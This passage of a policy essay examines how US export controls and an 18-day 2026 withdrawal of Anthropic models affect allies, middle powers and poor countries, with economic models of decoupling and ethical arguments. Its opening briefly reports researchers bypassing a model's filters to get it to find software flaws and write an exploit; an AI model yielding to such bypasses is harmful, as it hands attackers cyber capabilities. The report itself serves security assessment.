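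The concern turned out to come from a report by researchers at Amazon. They had bypassed Fable 5's filters and used the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting a flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tested could produce the same exploit, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order took away from allied governments a capability that an attacker could still get from a Chinese developer.

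*US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported that a second letter, on June 26, allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. The letter also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, but no foreign organization was on the list of recipients. The same day, OpenAI said it would at first offer its new GPT-5.6 only to partners that the US government had approved (Fortune, 2026).

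The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still discussing with the government which foreign organizations could have Mythos 5. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, and staff and computing power to help test them.

The ban lasted 18 days, and most users could manage without the two models by using an older American model or a Chinese open-weight one a few months behind. Allies worried more that the US government had imposed the ban without publishing criteria and had at first made no exception for them. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

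Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to the best models is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days, and they expect Washington to do so again. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had reviewed them (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). It had dropped the request by October 11 (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Both times Washington restricted even close allies and then gave way within weeks. Allies therefore have more reason to prepare for short, unpredictable interruptions than for permanent exclusion.

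### A ladder of access

The Trump administration wants other countries to depend on American AI. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of economic affairs, said at the Hudson Institute that "we must ensure American-led systems are the global default." A July 2025 executive order set up a program to promote exports of complete AI packages, from chips and data centers to models and applications, with help from government lenders.

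Helberg also leads Pax Silica, a coalition that the State Department launched in December 2025 to compete with China over AI supply chains, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026). By June 2026 it had 24 member countries, and 35 had signed a statement on AI opportunity, as reported in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, members promise only to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across all layers of the technology.

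Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* considers the coalition the best one available for keeping American technological leadership but finds few concrete results so far. The coalition's commitments are not binding, and Canada and Mexico are not members. One early project, Pax Pass, is meant to speed trusted shipments of AI goods through Panama. Bean points out that tracking cargo in real time could also help enforce export controls.

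American organizations that the government trusts have the best access, though even they cannot be sure of it. According to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*, a "trusted partner" program gives some companies leading models before the public gets them. Access also varies among allies. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let 18 countries buy chips freely but limited sales to Poland and Switzerland. The United Arab Emirates improved its position by accepting American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in exchange for an agreement for a five-gigawatt AI campus.

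This arrangement can last as long as no other supplier has chips as good as Nvidia's in large numbers, and as long as countries can reliably improve their access by cooperating.

Singapore is an early test of how a divided AI world would treat US partners. On November 15, 2026, it joined the United States and eight other countries in a declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). The signatories plan five working groups but took on no treaty obligations (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026). Four days later, a new US rule included Singapore among the countries to which advanced chip exports need a license, because of the risk that the chips would be diverted to China.

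### Southeast Asia under license

Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand fall under the same part of the rule. The rule has been in force for only a few weeks, and so far the visible response has come from companies, which paused shipments and loans. The three governments' responses to earlier American demands give some idea of what they will do.

Malaysia has mostly cooperated with the United States. In May 2025 one of its deputy ministers announced a national AI project that would use 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips, but the government withdrew her statement within about a day. That July it began requiring a permit for anyone who sends American AI chips onward from Malaysia. In February, Singapore had charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips.

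All four countries want the data centers that American companies are building, and the November rule lets those companies keep supplying their own sites. But the four also trade heavily with China, and Indonesia is a full member of BRICS, the group of large non-Western economies that includes China. They therefore have most reason to tighten customs checks just enough to keep their licenses, while staying open to Chinese customers below the rule's limit. If a data center in Johor lost its Chinese tenants and found no American ones, Malaysia would have a reason to consider Huawei's chips again, if Huawei had any to spare.

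### What other countries could withhold

The United States depends on its allies too. Without ASML's machines, Intel could not expand its most advanced production and TSMC could not equip its new factories in Arizona. American AI companies also need memory from South Korea, photoresist from Japan and finished processors from Taiwan.

These countries rarely threaten to withhold supplies. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American military protection, and ASML builds the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego, so Washington could stop Dutch production as easily as the Netherlands could stop American production. This mutual dependence limits what either side can demand. In August 2025 Washington announced it would end Samsung's and SK Hynix's standing permission to bring American tools into their factories in China. It then gave them a one-year approval for 2026, which kept the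 factories running but means South Korea now has to seek permission every year.

The main chokepoint China controls is rare earths, a group of metals used to make the strong magnets in cars, missiles and the motors inside lithography machines. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths, and in May Ford had to close a Chicago factory for a week for lack of magnets.

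That October, China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. It planned to judge applications case by case if the metals were for making chips at 14 nanometers or below. The rule closely resembled the American claim to authority over foreign products made with American technology. China suspended the rule under its November truce with the United States.

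Simple products can be chokepoints too. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. Beijing then blocked exports from the company's Chinese plant, which packaged most of its chips. The chips were cheap, and many other firms could in theory have made them, but carmakers could not approve replacements quickly, and Honda had to stop a factory in Mexico. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

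### Why repeated use weakens a chokepoint

A country that fears losing a supplier can pay for a backup. Suppose a cutoff would cost it *L*, the backup would cost *c* a year and would prevent a fraction *f* of the loss. The backup is worth buying when the yearly chance of a cutoff is above

*c* / (*f* × *L*).

If a cutoff would cost $10 billion and a backup that prevents 80% of the loss costs $200 million a year, the backup is worth buying once the yearly chance of a cutoff exceeds 2.5%. Before June 2026, many governments would probably have put the chance of losing access to American models below that threshold. Each new restriction raises their estimate. The threshold also falls as a country comes to rely more on AI, because the loss from a cutoff (*L*) grows, so a chokepoint can weaken even if nobody uses it again.

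The theory works only if a good backup exists. A backup that prevented a tenth of the loss would be worth buying only if the yearly chance of a cutoff was above 20%. For models, Chinese open-weight releases make *f* high. For advanced chips, *f* is close to zero in most countries, because Huawei cannot supply the chips and these countries cannot build their own factories. Repeated use should therefore weaken American control over models much sooner than control over chips.

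Earlier cases fit this pattern:

- The United States kept the ability to deny other countries GPS, its satellite navigation system, in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, though Europe's was not in service until 2016.
- In 2019 Japan restricted three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea during a political dispute. Japan's share of South Korea's imports of one of them, hydrogen fluoride, fell from about 42% to 8% in four years. For photoresist, which is harder to make, its share fell only from 93% to 77%.
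- China cut rare earth shipments to Japan during a dispute in 2010. Japan invested in an Australian producer, but still gets about 60% of its rare earths from China, down from about 90%.

A chokepoint can survive heavy use for a long time, as SWIFT has. Russia and China have both built alternatives, but most of the world's banks still use SWIFT because most other banks do. AI models are easier to replace, because a company can switch to another model in days or weeks if its software allows it, and it gains little from using the same model as other companies.

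Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop leading models from spreading, and Chatham House expects people to get around any single point of control. CEPA thinks the June ban has already led European and Asian customers to look for "less erratic sources". Governments may be doing so, but 18 days of lost access gives other customers little reason to give up a better model.

### Chinese models and chips abroad

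Chinese models have spread much further abroad than Chinese chips. A study by researchers at MIT and the model-sharing site Hugging Face found that Chinese open-weight models made up 17% of downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. In November 2025, Singapore's national AI program released a version of its Southeast Asian language model based on Alibaba's Qwen, after using Meta's and Google's models for earlier versions. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions.

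Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one company may download a model a thousand times and another may serve a million people from a single copy. They also bring Chinese developers little money. But an open-weight model requires no subscription that a foreign government can cancel, and after June 2026 that is a real advantage.

Huawei has shelved its plans to sell AI chips globally and has little to sell abroad. Even if it exported a tenth of its 2026 output, its foreign customers would share the equivalent of about 88,000 H100s, roughly what the Horinger data center alone holds. So for years to come, most people outside China who use Chinese models will run them on American chips.

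Most countries would choose this combination because it gives them the best hardware and at least two sources of models. It will last only as long as Chinese companies keep publishing their models and Washington allows American chips to run them, and neither is certain. Washington has already warned companies about running Chinese models on American chips, and in July 2026 it was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others publicly defended open-weight models that month. Beijing could also stop the supply of models. Compliance Week argues that China could control who receives a finished model by adding a little to rules it published in 2023.

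Countries can also join both sides on standards. India and the United Arab Emirates, for example, signed the American declaration in San Francisco and belong to BRICS. When Premier Li Qiang proposed China's world AI cooperation organization in July 2025, he warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Such a body could help poorer countries train engineers and agree on technical rules, but it could not give them chips that China doesn't have. The United Nations held its first global dialogue on AI governance in July 2026, but the Trump administration prefers deals with one country at a time, according to Chatham House.

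### What would close the blocs

The United States and China are already partly closed to each other's AI products. Anthropic and OpenAI do not serve customers in China, and Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had told state-funded data centers to use only Chinese chips. Some other governments have begun to restrict Chinese models. In early 2025 Italy blocked DeepSeek's app over privacy, and Australia and Taiwan barred it from government devices.

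Other countries have less reason to follow. China is the largest trading partner of many American allies, and a country that bans Chinese models loses its best fallback if Washington withdraws the American ones. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that the ban in June could push countries toward Chinese AI. But those countries could not join a full Chinese bloc, because China cannot yet supply one with enough chips.

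A closed Chinese bloc will become possible if Huawei and SMIC can make many more chips than China needs, which is unlikely before the 2030s. A war over Taiwan or a severe cyberattack traced to one side's models could divide the world much faster, by making governments willing to accept the losses from a split. Once two blocs formed, habit and separate software would help keep them apart. Companies would, for example, have to rework programs written for Nvidia's CUDA before running them on Huawei's chips. Smuggled chips and open-weight models would still cross between them. The blocs would probably break up starting with their least closely tied members, as those members found cheaper or better AI on the other side.

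### What middle powers can do

Middle powers have economic or diplomatic weight but do not produce the leading models. The largest have tried to buy more independence. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, but it still relies on American chips. CNAS found that about 70% of national AI projects involve a foreign partner, four-fifths of them American. It concluded that countries that build data centers to avoid American cloud companies mostly end up depending on another American supplier.

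Woodward and Rogoyski advise such countries not to try to match the leaders. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, and the cost of a leading model grows every year. They recommend combining several cheaper measures, so that after a withdrawal like the one in June, a country's systems would work less well but keep running.

| Measure | What it protects against | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
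| Negotiated guarantees of access | Sudden withdrawal | The other government can break them |
| Data centers at home that run open-weight or licensed models, for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Loss of foreign services | They need imported chips |
| Stored copies of open-weight models | An end to downloads | The copies fall behind if no new ones come |
| Regional computing shared by several countries | Budgets too small for useful capacity | Members must agree who pays and who goes first |
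| Training specialists | Being unable to run or judge a model | Specialists can emigrate |
| Ordinary cybersecurity | Attacks on unpatched systems and weak passwords | It does not secure access to AI |

A country's own data centers are harder to switch off from abroad than a subscription, and chips already installed keep working if new deliveries stop. That would give a government several years to find another supplier. But a budget of $100 million would buy little capacity. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3, which cost about $2.6 million at $40,000 each. If half the budget went on chips, the country could run 19 groups of 64. These could serve ministries, hospitals' most important systems and power grid operators, but not the whole economy.

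Older models are also less useful for cyber defense than for most other work. Defenders need hacking skills to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do, and open-weight models have recently trailed the best models in hacking by six or seven months. Meanwhile, attackers could get better models through stolen or fraudulent accounts. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that a trailing model gives only basic protection, so they also want governments to negotiate for access to the best ones.

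No court can make the United States keep a guarantee of access, the same problem that promises have in Fearon's theory of war. A guarantee is easier to believe if the country receiving it has something to withhold. The Netherlands could ask for published criteria, advance notice and an exemption for its cyber defenders in return for cooperating on ASML's exports. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could make similar bargains. Poland and Brazil have much less to offer, so guarantees would probably widen the differences among American allies and partners. Britain has no chokepoint either, but its AI Security Institute tests models that American companies want tested, which may have helped Britain regain access in October.

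Weaker countries could bargain together, and Chatham House hopes the UN dialogue will lead to more cooperation of this kind. They could also share computing, as the European Union plans to do with four or five AI "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each. Together these would have at most 500,000 chips, fewer than the some 550,000 that SpaceX's Colossus 2 alone had by August 2026. The European sites could run other people's models for a great many users, but the EU would still have to import all of their AI chips.

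## Who gains and who loses from a lasting division

A split in AI would affect incomes even in countries that could still get most of the AI they wanted, because it would also change what they could buy, whom they could sell to and whom they could learn from. Economists have estimated these losses, but the most detailed models of a split predate advanced AI and cover a much wider break in trade than today's export controls.

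### What a split costs and what it might save

The simplest cost is lost trade. A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips pays more for the same computing, and Nvidia loses the sale. Each side also moves workers and money into making things the other side made better or more cheaply.

Smaller markets raise prices too. If a chip costs $2 billion to design, that adds $200 to the cost of each chip when the company sells ten million, and $400 when it sells five million.

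Two blocs that keep their results secret from each other pay for some of the same research. If each spends $100 billion and 40% of their discoveries are the same, the world has spent $200 billion on $160 billion worth of discoveries.

The slower spread of ideas can cause the largest losses over time. Engineers learn from imported machines, foreign colleagues and competitors' products. Without these, each improvement comes later, and so do the improvements that build on it.

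A lasting division may also have benefits. Rivals may try more approaches and compete on price, as Chinese developers have done with their efficient open-weight models. A second chip industry would be useful if a war or an earthquake stopped the factories in Taiwan. Governments mostly justify the controls as a way to lower the risk of disaster, a benefit that none of the trade models include.

### The IMF's study of technological decoupling

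Cerdeiro, Eugster and colleagues (2021), in *Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), modeled barriers high enough to end nearly all trade in electronics, machinery and transport equipment between rival "hubs". They added up three losses:

- less trade, in a model of the world economy with eight regions;
- workers and capital in the wrong industries, in a second model with 165 countries and 17 sectors;
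- less learning from foreign research, which they estimated had added 0.4% to 0.5% a year to productivity in the leading countries from 2000 to 2013.

In this scenario, learning between the hubs stops for eight years and then recovers over three. Growth returns to its old rate, but output is permanently lower. The loss is around 5% of GDP for many economies. That is about ten times the estimated cost of the tariffs in the recent trade war, according to Bloomberg's *IMF’s Berger Warns China Tech Decoupling Would Hurt Global Economy* (2021).

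The outcome depends largely on whether other countries can keep trading with both sides or have to join the hub they trade with most. The table gives the percentage change in long-run output from the second loss alone. The OECD is a group of mostly rich countries that includes the United States, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

| | China–US split, others trade with both | China–US split, others must choose | China–OECD split, others trade with both | China–OECD split, others must choose |
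|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | −0.6 | −1.4 | −2.8 | −3.9 |
| United States | −0.4 | −0.7 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Germany | 0.0 | −3.3 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| South Korea | 0.1 | −2.0 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Japan | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Malaysia | 0.4 | −1.5 | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| Mexico | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Germany and South Korea lose almost nothing when China and the United States stop trading with each other, but a great deal when they have to choose a side. Malaysia gains as long as it can sell to everyone, but otherwise loses. Mexico gains in every case because it sells mainly to the United States and faces less Chinese competition there. The United States loses little because trade is a smaller part of its economy. China is nearly alone in the last column because only four countries, all small, trade more with it than with the whole OECD.

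These splits cover cars and factory machines as well as chips, so the figures are probably too high for the present controls if AI is an ordinary technology. They could be much too low if AI isn't ordinary, because the estimate of lost learning uses data that end in 2013. Cerdeiro and colleagues also left out foreign investment, industrial policy and incompatible standards, which they think could make a split hard to reverse.

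### Why lost learning hurts poorer countries most

Góes and Bekkers (2022) modeled learning differently in *The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation*. In their model, producers get ideas from the goods they buy, so a country learns more when its suppliers are more productive. Bekkers works at the World Trade Organization (WTO).

A simplified example shows why this matters most to poor countries. Suppose a poor country with a productivity of 1 buys 60% of its inputs at home and 40% from a rich country with a productivity of 4. The average productivity of its suppliers is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2. If it must replace the rich country with a neighbor whose productivity is 1.5, the average falls to 1.2. The rich country loses some cheap goods but few new ideas.

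Góes and Bekkers modelled a world split into a Western and an Eastern bloc by how countries vote at the United Nations, which put India in the Eastern bloc with China and Russia. They raised the cost of trade between the blocs until that trade fell by 98%. By 2040 incomes were 1% to 8% lower in the Western regions and 8% to 12% lower in the Eastern ones. In India, more expensive goods accounted for a loss of 1% to 2%, and missed learning for 7% to 10%. Nearly all of the West's losses came from trade alone.

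Moving Latin America from the Western bloc to the Eastern one in the model made its losses 2 to 2.5 times as large. This gives a middle-income country a strong economic reason to avoid choosing a bloc, or to choose the richer one if it must.

The scenario closest to the chip controls is a split in electronic equipment only, which reduced incomes by 0.4% to 1.9%, though electronic equipment includes far more than AI chips.

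The model has no neutral countries, which makes the larger figures less realistic. *Playing with blocs* (Bonadio, Huo and colleagues, 2024) sorted countries by whether trading with the United States and with China became easier or harder between 2015 and 2023. About a quarter had moved toward the United States, about a quarter toward China, and about half toward neither.

The first version of the study by Góes and Bekkers came out eight months before ChatGPT, and AI could make the losses from a division smaller or larger than they estimated. Open-weight models would still carry some ideas between the blocs without any trade in goods, which could reduce the losses. But if AI takes over much of the work of research, a bloc short of chips would also be able to do less research, and would lose more than the study estimates.

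### A one-off loss and a slower growth rate

The IMF study assumes that growth recovers after eleven years, and the WTO study ends in 2040. If a division lasts longer, the most important question is whether it permanently slows growth.

An economy that grows by 2% a year is 2.7 times as large after 50 years. At 1.5% it is 2.1 times as large, so the slower growth leaves people 22% poorer than they would have been. A one-off loss of 5% leaves them 5% poorer every year. Slower growth does less damage at first, but after about ten years it has cut income by more than 5%. After about 21 years the total loss from slower growth is also larger, if each year's percentage loss counts equally.

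The same arithmetic applies to the IMF's estimate of how much learning from foreigners adds to growth. If a country lost 0.4 points of growth a year, its output would end up about 3% lower after eight years and 18% lower after 50. No bloc would lose all of this learning, since its members would still learn from each other, but the size of the loss depends heavily on the assumption that growth recovers.

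### Technologies that arrive but go unused

Poor countries were falling behind in their use of technology long before anyone restricted AI chips. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) summarizes a study by the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri of 25 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. New technologies do now reach poor countries much sooner. The average delay between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country was 42 years across all 25, but six years for the internet.

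Once a technology has arrived, though, poor countries use it less than rich ones, and this gap has grown. On average, countries outside the West use a technology 47% as intensively as Western countries do. Comin and Mestieri attribute most of the growth in income differences since the mid-nineteenth century to this gap in use.

AI seems to be following the same pattern. It had 1.2 billion users within three years, nearly 70% in developing countries, according to the United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence*. But two in three people use it in some rich countries, compared with about one in twenty in many of the poorest.

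A phone app can reach Malawi on the day it comes out in California, but a Malawian factory that wants to use AI also needs reliable electricity, machines, credit and managers who can reorganize the work. For most poor countries, these are larger obstacles than American export licenses. A lag of several years in using AI also matters far more to them than the gap of a few months between the best American and Chinese models.

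### If AI makes growth much faster

A lag in use would cause far greater losses if AI greatly accelerated growth in the leading economies. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, tries to estimate these losses in *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026). Its author, Rafael Latham-Proença, makes grants to speed up growth in poor countries, so his conclusion supports his own work.

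He treats the economy as a list of tasks and assumes that a company gives a task to a machine as soon as the machine is cheaper than a worker. In his example, a robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money in Seattle, where the worker it replaces costs $65,000. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, a worker costs $2,000. If the cost of robots halved every three years, it would take about 14 years to fall to that level. The real difference in labor costs is smaller, because workers in poor countries usually get less done in a day.

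The central case assumes that AI takes 15 years to automate the leading economies, which for this purpose include China's. Poor countries follow the same path ten years later. The income gap that the delay creates eventually reaches a factor of

e^(*B* × *D*),

where *B* is the yearly growth that AI adds once automation is complete and *D* is the delay in years. If growth rises from 2% to 18%, *B* is 0.16, and a ten-year delay gives e^1.6, or about 5. After 25 years, people in poor countries would have a fifth of the income they would have had with no delay. As in Davidson's growth argument, a constant delay turns into a widening difference in output.

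The 18% is an assumption. Latham-Proença took it from a theoretical scenario by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which machines do all the work and the economy reinvests 56% of its output, roughly twice today's share. Other assumptions give much smaller gaps:

| Growth in the leading economies | Basis | Income gap from a ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | All remaining human tasks automated | 5.0 times |
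| 12.1% | Three-quarters automated | 2.7 times |
| 7.7% | Half automated | 1.8 times |
| 5% | AI experts' forecast for 2050 if progress is rapid | 1.35 times |
| 2.5% | AI adds half a point | 1.05 times |

The last row is close to the mildest scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), in which AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. The size of the loss therefore depends mainly on whether machines come to do most physical work as well as office work.

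What happens afterward is just as uncertain. The gap stays at its final size if growth stays high everywhere, but the poor countries catch up after their delay if the boost from AI fades. They could also catch up by growing faster than the leaders, but Coefficient Giving thinks that would require them to gain mainly from ideas they could copy for free, whereas many of AI's benefits will come from expensive machines.

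The model leaves out trade, migration and capital flows. Some poor countries would sell more minerals to the economies that build the robots. But robots might also take over the kind of low-wage factory work through which South Korea and China began to catch up.

If American and Chinese AI were divided, licenses, separate standards and a shortage of chips would lengthen the delay, but competition between the two suppliers could shorten it, especially if China kept giving away good models. In the central case, one extra year of delay would leave incomes in poor countries about 15% lower at the end of the period, a larger loss than the worst result in the WTO study. With growth of only 5%, the loss would be about 3%.

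### Divergence as a danger and as a goal

The term "Great Divergence" originally described how industrial countries pulled away from the rest of the world in the nineteenth century. The White House and the United Nations have both applied it to AI, but they hope for opposite outcomes.

The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) collects estimates of how much AI will add to output, most of them over about ten years. They range from about 1%, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, to 45%. The council mostly sets aside AI that could do all human work, the case Coefficient Giving starts from, so the two analyses don't contradict each other on growth.

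Coefficient Giving and the Council of Economic Advisers differ in whose income they want to raise. Coefficient Giving looks for ways to help poor countries catch up. The Council notes that low-income countries accounted for less than 1% of the world's AI use in 2024, partly for lack of electricity, but its policy section is about "American AI dominance". By April the administration was writing of "global supremacy through technology exports" in *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2026).

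One piece of the council's evidence for the benefits of joining the American side is weak. The council points out that the economies in Pax Silica, the American coalition on AI supply chains, grew by an average of 2.5% a year, more than twice as fast as the G7. But these figures end in the third quarter of 2025, before the coalition existed, so membership can't have caused the growth.

Europe could be among the losers. The council puts private investment in AI from 2013 to 2024 at more than $470 billion in the United States and about $50 billion in the European Union.

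The United Nations Development Programme warns in *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) that AI could undo much of the progress that poorer countries have made in catching up over the last half-century, even though it could also add about two percentage points to yearly growth in Asia and the Pacific. In *The Next Great Divergence*, a presentation of the same research, Schellekens (2025) describes two ways for a country to fall behind. It may lack the skills and infrastructure to benefit from AI, or the money to retrain people whose jobs disappear.

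The WTO estimates that by 2040 AI could make world trade 34% to 37% larger than it would otherwise be. It also estimates that incomes could rise by 15% in low-income countries and 14% in middle-income ones if poorer countries halved the gap between their digital infrastructure and that of rich ones, according to DevelopmentAid's *Artificial intelligence could transform world trade with right policies, report*. These estimates are not based on a model of a split between the United States and China, but a split that kept poorer countries from catching up would deprive them of these gains.

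### Counting gains to rich and poor

A policy can raise the world's total income and still leave most people worse off. To weigh gains to some people against losses to others, economists often assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of income:

*u* = ln *c*,

where *c* is a person's yearly income. If it rises by 1%, well-being rises by ln(1.01*c*) − ln *c* = ln 1.01, or about 0.01, whatever *c* was. A 1% raise therefore counts equally for a banker and a farmer. The same number of dollars does not. An extra $1,000 raises the well-being of someone on $2,000 a year by ln 1.5, or 0.41, and that of someone on $50,000 by only 0.02. It does about 20 times as much good for the poorer person.

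Suppose a lasting division made 1.2 billion people on $50,000 a year 5% richer, and 5.4 billion people on $4,200 a year 5% poorer. The rich would gain $3 trillion a year and the poor would lose $1.1 trillion, so world income would rise by almost $2 trillion. Total well-being would fall, because more than four times as many people would lose 5% of their income as would gain 5%.

Latham-Proença uses this formula to compare the delay with other causes of suffering. Under his central assumptions, shortening the delay by one year would do as much good as saving about 115 million lives. That figure depends on growth of 18% and on an exchange rate between income and lives that his employer chose.

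Logarithmic utility may also give too much weight to the rich. Under it, doubling a billionaire's income counts as much as doubling a farmer's. Some economists use a formula such as *u* = −1/*c*, in which an equal percentage gain is worth more to the poorer person. With that formula, the losses in India and Africa would count for still more relative to the gains in America.

### What income leaves out

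People also care about who makes the rules they live under. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, wrote that whoever is in power when AI transforms the world might be able to lock in their position, "plausibly for billions of years". If he is right, a lead of a few years at that point could matter more than a century of lost trade. A milder form of the problem already exists. Schellekens warns that governments without the expertise to regulate AI will come to depend on foreign systems they cannot inspect.

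AI can also help a government stay in power against its people's wishes. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and that later unrest was smaller where they had bought it. The companies that won these contracts also later produced more new software for ordinary customers, so repression helped the industry grow.

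Chip controls can do little to limit surveillance in China now. Facial recognition needs much less computing than a leading language model. If the Chinese government had a model read 5,000 tokens of messages a day from each of the country's 1.1 billion internet users, the model would process 5.5 trillion tokens a day, less than a fifth of what the country was already processing daily in mid-2025.

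The remaining benefit that supporters of the controls expect is a lower risk of catastrophe. Suppose a division costs everyone 1.9% of their income every year, the worst result in the WTO's electronics scenario. Under logarithmic utility, that lowers well-being by 0.019 a year. A catastrophe that permanently halved everyone's income would lower it by ln 2, or 0.69, a year. The division would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of that catastrophe by at least about 2.8 percentage points. If the division cost 5% of income, it would have to lower the chance by 7.4 points. If the catastrophe killed everyone, a much smaller reduction would be enough.

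The calculation is of little use while experts disagree about whether a lead lowers the risk or raises it by making war more likely.

### Whether a democratic lead is worth its cost

Supporters of the controls, including Amodei, argue that somebody will probably be ahead when AI becomes decisive, and that it should be governments voters can remove. Courts, newspapers and opposition parties can expose abuses in a democracy, whereas the Chinese Communist Party allows no organized opposition. If the cost is a percent or two of income, as in the electronics scenario, many people would consider it low. Rich countries have often spent more than that on defense.

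The best reply is that only Americans can vote out the American government, and about 96% of the world's people are not American. In June 2026, that government ordered Anthropic's best models taken away from European users, who could not vote it out. A decisive lead could also weaken democracy at home. Governments have had to listen to their people partly because they needed them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI did that work, a president or small group that controlled the systems would need the consent of far fewer people.

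This reply doesn't show that a Chinese lead would be better for the other 96%, but it is a stronger argument against letting one government hold the lead alone. If the leader belonged to an alliance in which the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could each withhold something essential, more people would have some say in how it used its power, though Nigerians and Indonesians still would not.

### Whether exclusion is unjust

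An engineer born in Chengdu did not choose her country and has no vote on its policy, yet the controls limit what she can build because of what her government might do. The WTO study suggests that a full split would bring the heaviest losses to people in India and other poor countries, who had no part in the dispute.

Obstructing people is also different from failing to help them. The philosopher Thomas Pogge argues in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002) that rich countries have a strict duty not to impose rules that foreseeably keep others poor, whatever they think about giving aid. An export control is such a rule if it makes poor people poorer, because it blocks a sale that both buyer and seller want.

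John Rawls set a lower standard in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He thought that rich societies must help poor ones until they can support decent institutions of their own, and that a difference in wealth beyond that point is not in itself unjust. By this standard, the United States could justly keep a lasting lead over China, but it would still owe help to Malawi.

Defenders of the controls can reply that a government is entitled to forbid its companies to sell things that might be used to attack its citizens. Few people think it unjust to refuse to export missile parts to a country, even though the refusal also affects innocent engineers there. Defenders can add that most people in poor countries lack AI because they lack electricity and money, and would still lack it if the United States lifted every control.

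That is a good defense of limits on chips that could strengthen an opposing army. It is a weaker defense of the aim BIS stated in December 2024, which was to impair the growth of a whole Chinese industry. It does not justify making third countries choose a side, which caused many of the largest losses in the IMF study.

A bloc that wanted to keep its lead could compensate the poor countries its controls harm by helping them put AI to productive use sooner. Even with growth of 5%, doing so one year sooner would raise their incomes by about 3%, more than the 1.9% that a split in electronics costs the worst-hit region. The help would have to go mainly into power lines, machines and training, since cheap access to a chatbot would not remove the main obstacles. But Coefficient Giving does not yet know which policies would shorten the delay.
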